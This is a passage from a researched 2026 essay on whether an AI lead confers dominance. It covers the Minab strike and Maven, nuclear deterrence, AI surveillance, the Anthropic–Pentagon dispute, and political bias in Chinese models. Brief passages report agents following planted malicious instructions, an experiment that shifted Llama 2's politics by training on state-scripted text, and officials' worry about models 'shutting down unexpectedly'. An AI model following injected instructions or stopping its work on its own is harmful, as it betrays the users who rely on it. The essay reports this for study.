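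Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Maven could produce targets quickly, but it couldn't predict whether destroying them would make Iran give in. This is a serious problem for claim B, because a country can use AI to fight much faster and still not get what it went to war for.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to KEYT.

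Press accounts agree that the Americans were relying on old intelligence and believed the site was part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* found that public information showed a school there, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who didn't compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

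The accounts disagree about Maven's part in the mistake. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the mistake was probably a common kind of human error. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that officers had ignored the targeting platform's warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

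By September there was more evidence against the system. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unpublished Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, reliance on Maven and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

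These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended a site from an old list, and a person could have approved it without following up on the warning. The military can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed a bad map and databases that still had the embassy at its old address.

AI can increase the number of wrong targets an army strikes in a day. If 1% of the entries in a target list are wrong, a force that strikes 50 targets a day will hit a wrong one every two days on average, while a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten on the first day, before anyone can learn from the first mistake. If checking each target takes one analyst an hour, checking 1,000 a day would require 42 analysts on duty at all times.

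Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that these deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the error if it simply copies what the military already does. He is more concerned with whether anyone checks the results afterwards than with whether a person or a machine decides. AI could also help with the checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

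The Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November, so Maven's share of the blame remains uncertain. Investigators submitted the findings to Cooper's headquarters in April, KEYT reports, and an official there attributed the delay to failures that went back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

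### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but China had about 600 warheads in 2025. An AI lead wouldn't be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense while China or Russia could still destroy the leader's cities. Whether an AI lead could bring dominance therefore depends on whether rivals keep their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on their nuclear forces.

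Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, as do Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both works for two ways this might happen. AI might find all of the rival's submarines, as Amodei worries, and its mobile missile launchers too, so that the leader could destroy them all at once. Or the leader might have a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to a report quoted by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, a country with sole possession of superintelligence would be to others as "the Conquistadors to the Aztecs".

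Fearon replies that either would be extremely hard. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same moment, using thousands of parts and procedures that nobody could test together beforehand. Suppose there are 100 such targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance for each target were 99.9%, the probability would rise to about 90%, but the attacker would still have a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

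The other side could also make the task harder, often cheaply. Fearon's examples include:

- Decoys, which multiply the number of things an attacker has to find.
- Command systems with no connection to outside networks, and printed tables of random codes.
- Missiles that change course unpredictably on the way to their target.
- Submarines in large lakes, such as Baikal in Russia, where enemy navies can't follow.
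- Small bombs that agents smuggle into the enemy's country in advance, which no missile defence would stop.

Russia has already done something like this. It developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances underwater, partly because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon concludes that AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. His example is North Korea, whose few nuclear weapons protect it from invasion even though the United States has thousands more. He compares a conflict between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. In the auction, the side that cares more about the outcome can win even with a weaker army.

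But his countermeasures take time. The United States left the treaty that limited missile defences in 2002, and Russia didn't unveil Poseidon until 2018. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a rival might not finish its countermeasures before it needed them. China has fewer warheads and launchers to hide than Russia. A single flaw in its command system might also disable many weapons at once, in which case the chances in the calculation wouldn't be independent.

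This dispute stems from a disagreement about what superintelligence could do. Fearon objects that if people can assume it has any power physics allows, they can claim it would overcome every defence, which leaves nothing to discuss. He also admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues think it may be impossible to predict what such a system could do, and they compare people who attempt it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

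Fearon's argument is much stronger for a lead of three to seven months in systems like today's. China's launchers and submarines already exist, and no current model comes close to finding all of them. There is no comparable evidence about AI far beyond human ability, so confidence in either side's argument is hard to justify there.

Even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon may not bring domination. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union helped communists take power across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly did not prevent this partly because limited production left the United States with only about 50 bombs in 1948, and partly because American leaders were unwilling to start another world war to use their advantage.

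### Why fear of a lead could start a war

Even a lead that isn't decisive can be dangerous because, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged, a government that is falling behind may prefer to attack while it still can. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more here than how close it really is. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the premise that China would expect to lose its place as a great power, or expect the Communist Party to lose its rule, if the United States alone had superintelligence.

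Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading country can't convincingly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. A democracy might mean such a promise, but its rival would also have to trust every later president. Anthropic hopes an American lead would give Washington more leverage over Beijing. That might bring China to the negotiating table, but without a promise it can trust, China might attack instead.

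Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance, starting with cyberattacks and if necessary bombing its data centres. They hope the threat will deter every country from seeking dominance. But such threats depend on knowing how far the other side has got, and a breakthrough in training, unlike a missile silo, might leave no trace visible to satellites. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could form very different views of the balance of power and both expect to win.

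There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a large AI programme, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely risky. In 1963 President Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb the next year. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. However, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

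Such fears are most likely to matter over Taiwan. A blockade or invasion would cut off the chips on which the American lead depends, without an attack on American soil. China would suffer too, since its companies buy many chips from Taiwan. American export controls help preserve the American lead, but because they already deny Chinese companies most of the best chips, they also leave China with less to lose in AI than the United States.

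AI could also make an attack on Taiwan more tempting. Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable these forces at the start of a war. He recommends spreading American and allied missiles among submarines, bombers and trucks, which would be harder to find.

Mueller notes that the leader, too, might strike first once it had developed advanced AI, to stop others from catching up. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put less effort into winning the race and more into surviving it, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. Chip factories outside Taiwan would serve the same purpose, because China would then have less to gain from attacking the island to slow American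 AI.

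## Whether democracies and autocracies use AI differently on their own people

Claim C, that a leading country's ideology determines how it uses AI, is easiest to test by looking at domestic use, because few governments have fought a war with AI but dozens use it to police their own people. If democracies and autocracies already used AI for policing in much the same way, it would be hard to believe that a large lead in AI would make them behave differently.

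### How police in Xinjiang chose whom to detain

Xinjiang, in north-western China, has about 26 million people. More than half belong to ethnic minorities, most of them Muslim, and the Uyghurs are the largest group. After attacks killed dozens of civilians in 2013 and 2014, the government began a campaign against terrorism and "religious extremism". Chen Quanguo, who became the region's Party secretary in 2016, greatly expanded the campaign. Under him, police collected information in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that picked out people for officers to investigate.

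In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of the phone app that officers used with this platform. The German security company Cure53 helped it reverse-engineer the app. Officers entered details such as a person's height, blood type and car. The platform also collected data from checkpoints, facial recognition cameras, and devices that logged the phones of people passing by. Separately, officials collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

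Much of the flagging needed no advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found simple rules in the code, such as one that officers should investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. People could also become suspects for using an unusual amount of electricity or having any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones.

According to documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two thirds, to "education and training" camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. A separate bulletin told officials to send anyone they couldn't clear of suspicion for training, and they didn't have to prove anything to a judge first.

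The searches rarely found anything violent. In Urumqi, the regional capital, police searched 1.2 million phones over nine months in 2017 and 2018 for files that matched a list of supposedly terrorist material. Human Rights Watch obtained the results and found matches on about 1,400 phones, or one in 860. More than half of the matching files were ordinary Islamic religious material.

In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Chinese officials describe the camps as vocational training centers meant to prevent terrorism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had finished. The best evidence dates from 2016 to 2019, so it shows what the Party was willing to do with fairly crude software, but not how its police use AI models in 2026.

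### Who has the tools

AI surveillance is common in both democracies and autocracies. In 2019 Steven Feldstein published an index of it for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He found the technology in at least 75 of 176 countries, which often bought it from Chinese or American companies. Liberal democracies were more likely to use it (51%) than closed autocracies (37%), which hold no real elections for their leaders. Wealth probably explains much of that gap, since many of the closed autocracies were poor.

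Feldstein's index counted a country as a user of AI surveillance whether its police were looking for missing children or for dissidents. His 2022 update found AI or big-data surveillance in at least 97 of 179 countries, but it also didn't record what the tools were used for. Beraja and colleagues found that police in China buy more facial recognition after unrest, which is a clue to its purpose there.

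V-Dem's expert surveys come closer to separating ownership from use. V-Dem asks experts whether a government is technically able to block websites and, separately, how often it blocks political ones. A government can score high on capacity and low on practice, as one would expect of a rich democracy. No comparable survey does this well for facial recognition or predictive policing, so the comparison has to rely on individual cases.

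### Policing in democracies

In the German state of Hesse, police use a Palantir system that combines their databases, much as the Xinjiang platform did on a far larger scale. In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state's law gave police too much freedom to use people's data to generate suspicions about them. Hesse then rewrote the law and kept the system.

British police scan faces in the street and compare them with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had done this unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The practice then grew under new guidance. In the year to September 2025, London's police scanned about 3 million faces, made 962 arrests and reported ten false alerts.

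American rules vary by city and state. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face with a shoplifter's, and held him for about 30 hours. He sued, and under the 2024 settlement Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone, and it limits live facial recognition to serious cases. The Act does not apply to national security uses.

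In all these places the police kept a powerful tool, but a court or legislature restricted it, usually some years after the police had started using it. The restrictions are real, but they depend on somebody finding out and having the money or the backing to sue.

### Foreigners, suspects and people without a vote

Democracies are much less careful with people who aren't citizens. American immigration officers scan faces in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. According to a government document that the news site 404 Media published in 2025, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' posts for apparent support for Hamas and cancel visas. That September a federal judge ruled that the administration's policy of detaining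 and deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

Israel holds competitive elections, but most Palestinians in the occupied West Bank can't vote in them. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that a facial recognition system called Red Wolf helped determine whether Palestinians could pass through checkpoints in Hebron. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. These cases fit selectorate theory, in which leaders look after the people whose support they need.

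Intelligence agencies also have more freedom than the police. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had improperly searched this data about 278,000 times. Its targets included people arrested at racial justice protests and people suspected of storming the Capitol. After the FBI tightened its rules, its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to 57,000 in 2023. But limiting how often analysts search would protect Americans less if an AI model read all the messages.

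Agencies can sometimes avoid warrants by buying data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but several agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. The House passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

That gap in the law was part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of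 its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency could lawfully buy location records and have a model combine them with social media posts and camera footage into an account of each person's life. He objected to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them, in his view, given the harm a mistake could cause.

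In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having a say. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that he had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

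Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared that the company might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that he cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that he didn't object to that use. The company also gave the district court evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the government didn't rebut that evidence.

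The contract term mattered even if neither side wanted mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the law leaves so much open. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary can rewrite it. American law also has no settled definition of mass surveillance, so an official could sincerely call it illegal while his agency went on buying records in bulk.

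### The break and the court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that might compromise military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

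After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. Yet the next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close here".

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that one of the two laws covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would do so. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

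On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which dates from 2018 and defines risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also thought Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

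In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile the 2018 label stands. Its practical effect is roughly what MeriTalk described in April, after two preliminary rulings: contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it.

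### Law, a company's choice or a creed

Neither court was asked whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The limits on those two uses came from Anthropic, and they were weak because they existed only in a contract and Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude. A company's refusal also protects nobody if a competitor accepts the work, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

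Political ideology doesn't easily explain the dispute, because both sides made democratic arguments. Hegseth called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", since elected leaders, not company executives, command the armed forces. Amodei thought that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Hegseth's argument has some force, because a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something the public wants, and voters can't remove its chief executive.

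American law partly protected Anthropic's freedom to say no to the government. The company could refuse in public, sue, and win part of its case. Its supporters in court included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A Chinese company would have no such chance against the army, because China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support intelligence work and the country's courts answer to the Communist Party.

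Congress could write its own limits. A Senate panel approved some in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include them in the 2027 defence bill.

### Whether AI can replace the enforcers

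Anthropic had some power over the Pentagon because the Pentagon used its product. Soldiers and police have a similar power over rulers, and Amodei worries that AI will take it away. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein similarly argues that AI helps autocrats deal with disloyal agents and costs far less than older kinds of surveillance.

AI can plausibly already make surveillance cheaper. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and many more informants. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people writes 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes) a day, and a small model can read a million tokens for ten cents. Reading everything would cost $280,000 a day, or about $100 million a year, compared with the well over $100 billion a year that China spends on public security.

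But people still have to act on what the model finds. Each name from the Xinjiang platform meant a visit, an interrogation or an arrest. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for police and security jobs in the region in the year after Chen arrived, and the government sent more than a million officials to stay with local families. Automation there created more work for enforcers. That would change if robots could make arrests and guard camps, but none can yet.

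*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) identifies another difficulty, which is choosing the threshold at which a predictive system flags someone as a threat. A low threshold flags many harmless people, which creates resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. In a hypothetical city of 10 million people where 1,000 are planning a protest, a system that detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. With a stricter threshold, it might wrongly flag only 0.1% but detect only half of the planners. The police would still have about 10,000 wrong names and would miss 500 planners.

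A government can use a low threshold for detaining people if it doesn't mind detaining innocent ones and they can't do anything about it. The Party seems to have accepted detaining innocent people in Xinjiang, where those it detained were a minority in the country. Treating the whole of China that way would be much more dangerous for the Party.

Recognising a known face is easier than predicting disloyalty, as London's ten false alerts suggest. In China, for example, protests against Covid lockdowns grew over months in 2022 despite heavy censorship and surveillance, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* recounts. Police later used phone data and cameras to track down participants, but by then the government was abandoning the lockdowns.

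Autocrats also have more to fear from regime insiders than from popular uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them. AI could help a ruler watch his generals too, but he would then have to trust whoever ran the AI. For now, AI can replace many of the people who monitor calls and messages, but few of the soldiers and police who might refuse an order to shoot.

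### What frightened people leave out of the data

Using AI to read what people write is less useful if they don't write what they think. Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem". In his experiment, self-censorship had made Weibo posts poor data for an automated censor. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the censor's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. It fell further in a crisis, when people started to reveal their real opinions and a government would most need the censor.

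In 2022 some Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Software trained to find forbidden words had nothing to detect until censors labeled pictures of blank paper as political. Internet users also keep inventing puns and euphemisms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which thinks posts from foreign platforms can only partly fill the gaps. Farrell points out that autocracies have long tried to get around the same problem by running opinion polls whose results only officials may see.

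Yang's evidence comes from one country and one task, and it predates today's large language models. Fear also doesn't stop a state from tracking people's phones. The Xinjiang platform hardly needed honest opinions, because under its rules driving a neighbour's car or using a messaging app was reason enough to investigate someone. Bad data will probably keep an autocrat from knowing what the public thinks, but it probably won't make a particular person much harder to find.

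### Which differences are large

Democracies and autocracies differ most in what happens to people after a computer wrongly flags them, and much less in the tools they own or how freely they watch foreigners. Robert Williams spent a night in jail and later got the Detroit police to change their rules. A Uyghur flagged for having a certain app could spend months in a camp, with no court to appeal to.

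These comparisons can't separate ideology from institutions, since Germany and China differ in both. Hungary is a more useful case because its institutions changed. By 2025, Viktor Orbán's party had spent 15 years weakening the courts and the press, and V-Dem no longer classed the country as a democracy. That March, its parliament passed a law allowing the government to ban Pride marches and the police to identify marchers by facial recognition. At least 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police announced that they wouldn't punish attendees. The institutional view predicts such a law, but Orbán had also openly rejected liberal democracy since 2014, so his beliefs may have mattered too.

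The United States in 1942 is a harder case for both explanations. Its elections, courts and democratic creed didn't stop the government from forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, most of them citizens, into camps. The Census Bureau helped by showing where they lived. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their removal from the West Coast, but it ruled on the same day that the government couldn't keep holding citizens it accepted were loyal. That ruling helped end the detentions, and most of the camps closed within a year.

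Beliefs explain the choice of victims better than institutions do. American officials didn't intern German Americans on anything like the scale they interned Japanese Americans, and the Party hasn't built camps to punish Han Chinese for practices comparable to ordinary Muslim observance. Xinjiang and Shanghai are under the same court system and one-party rule, but Shanghai has had no similar camps. But whether police can act on a prejudice, how many people they can detain and how long the detentions continue depend mostly on who can stop them. On this evidence, an American government with a large AI lead would probably treat its own citizens much better than the Chinese government treats its own, for as long as American courts and elections work. Foreigners would have less reason to expect such treatment.

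## Whether a leading country's values spread with its models

Hundreds of millions of people outside the United States and China use American or Chinese AI models. If those models carry political values, a leading country could influence other societies without threatening anyone, just by offering better or cheaper products. This is a milder version of claim C. Researchers can test it by asking models political questions and looking at who buys which technology.

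### How values get into a model

A language model starts by learning to predict text, most of it from the web, so it picks up whatever views are common there. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, a step called fine-tuning, which teaches it what tone to take and which questions to decline. The company that runs the model can also add standing instructions, or a filter that blocks certain questions and answers. A law can affect any of these stages.

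Someone who downloads a model gets whatever it learned in training, but not the filters that run on the company's servers. *R1dacted* (2025) describes about 10,000 English prompts that reliably trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model. The censorship persisted in copies of R1 that researchers ran on their own computers, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia.

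Governments can also influence models they don't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected with a public collection of web text used for training. They found long matching passages in 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so leaving out official sources wouldn't remove most of them.

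Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by giving extra training to Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The original model agreed that China was an autocracy, while the retrained one denied it and cited the country's "people's democracy". Llama 2 is small and old, but commercial American models also describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

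The pattern extends beyond China. One comparison covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models answering in the country's language were more favourable about its government. This is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it suggests that a government can put its views into foreign models without leading in AI.

### What the two governments require

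China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). According to CEIAS, the company submits 2,000 questions for this assessment, and its model must refuse or acceptably answer at least 90% of them while wrongly refusing no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the internet regulator.

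President Trump's order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is much narrower.

| | China's 2023 rules | US order of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| What they must do | Uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content that threatens the state or national unity | Make models truthful and avoid deliberately building in partisan views |
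| Who checks | The internet regulator, before launch and in later audits | The agency that buys the model |
| Penalty | Fines or closure | Loss of the contract, and possibly the cost of replacing the model |

The order calls for ideological neutrality, but it pushes models in a political direction because the only ideology it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Trump's opponents tend to support. An American company can ignore the order and sell to customers other than the federal government, though the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how severely an administration can punish a supplier it dislikes. A company may also prefer to sell one version to all its customers, which would extend the order's influence beyond government. But American companies can still offer the public chatbots that criticise the president, whereas a Chinese company could lose its business if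 it let its chatbot criticise Xi.

China's rules don't apply to models that companies offer only abroad. The rules still affect foreign users, probably because training one model for both markets is cheaper than training two.

### What the tests find

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in January 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, rather than asking the models for their opinions. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was on a five-point scale. American models in English rated some people much higher than Chinese models in Chinese did, and these were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The people the Chinese models rated higher were mostly Soviet, North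 Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Other results are harder to explain as a contest between democracy and autocracy. The largest regional difference was between models from Arab countries and all the others. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models designed for foreign users differed from those designed for the home market. Language often had much the same effect as the region where a model was made.

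Pan and Xu tested censorship more directly by asking models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, although a weak model could make that mistake without any censorship.

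Three further results suggest that regulation explains much of the gap. The gap shrank on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse. It was much larger than the difference between Chinese and English prompts, so training data in Chinese can't fully account for it. And the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, ChatGLM, was released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that this doesn't prove the rules were the cause, since ChatGLM also came from a university, which might also explain its fewer refusals.

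NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), the best-known American government test, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though this ratio doesn't show how common these narratives were. Anthropic's figures for compliance with malicious requests, 94% for DeepSeek and 8% for American models, also come from this evaluation.

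A chatbot's willingness to help criminals is poor evidence of communist values, because the Party doesn't want that either. It more likely means that DeepSeek did less safety training, which would also explain why AI agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers. The commerce secretary used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", so the government had an interest in the result. But independent tests also find a political difference.

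Chinese models of 2026 are more varied. In October, Ozerov (*How pro-China are Chinese models?*, 2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the evidence. Recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refused to answer, but they often endorsed official positions. Their answers favoured China more in Chinese, and generally less when the models were told they were working for a company in the United States. Some American models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives at times.

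When a model refuses to answer, users at least know that something is missing. In April, CEIAS found a less obvious problem when it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, about a third of the answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and about a quarter of those from DeepSeek V3.2 abandoned the country in question and repeated Chinese policy instead. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon switched to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On the ten worst topics, 24% of the four models' English answers and 59% of their Mandarin answers contained a lot of official Chinese material. The test has limits because CEIAS asked each question only once, used a marketplace whose suppliers may alter the models, and had Claude score the answers.

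The German company Aleph Alpha compared models on 967 questions about subjects sensitive in China. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the results, puts the share of balanced answers at 17 to 41% for six Chinese models, 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, a French model. Aleph Alpha sells AI to European governments that want to avoid foreign suppliers, so it gains from such findings. But its results agree with the others that the average Chinese model is closer to the Party's position than the average Western one.

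The difference seems to come more from enforcement than from belief. All four Chinese models in the CEIAS test followed the official line on Taiwan to some degree, even in answers about food, but they varied widely on other countries' human rights. Engineers at the four companies probably don't all share the same views, but their models all have to pass the same government test. American companies face no such test for products they sell to the public, so their models vary more with each company's choices. None of these comparisons measured whether people who read the answers changed their minds.

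### What survives retraining

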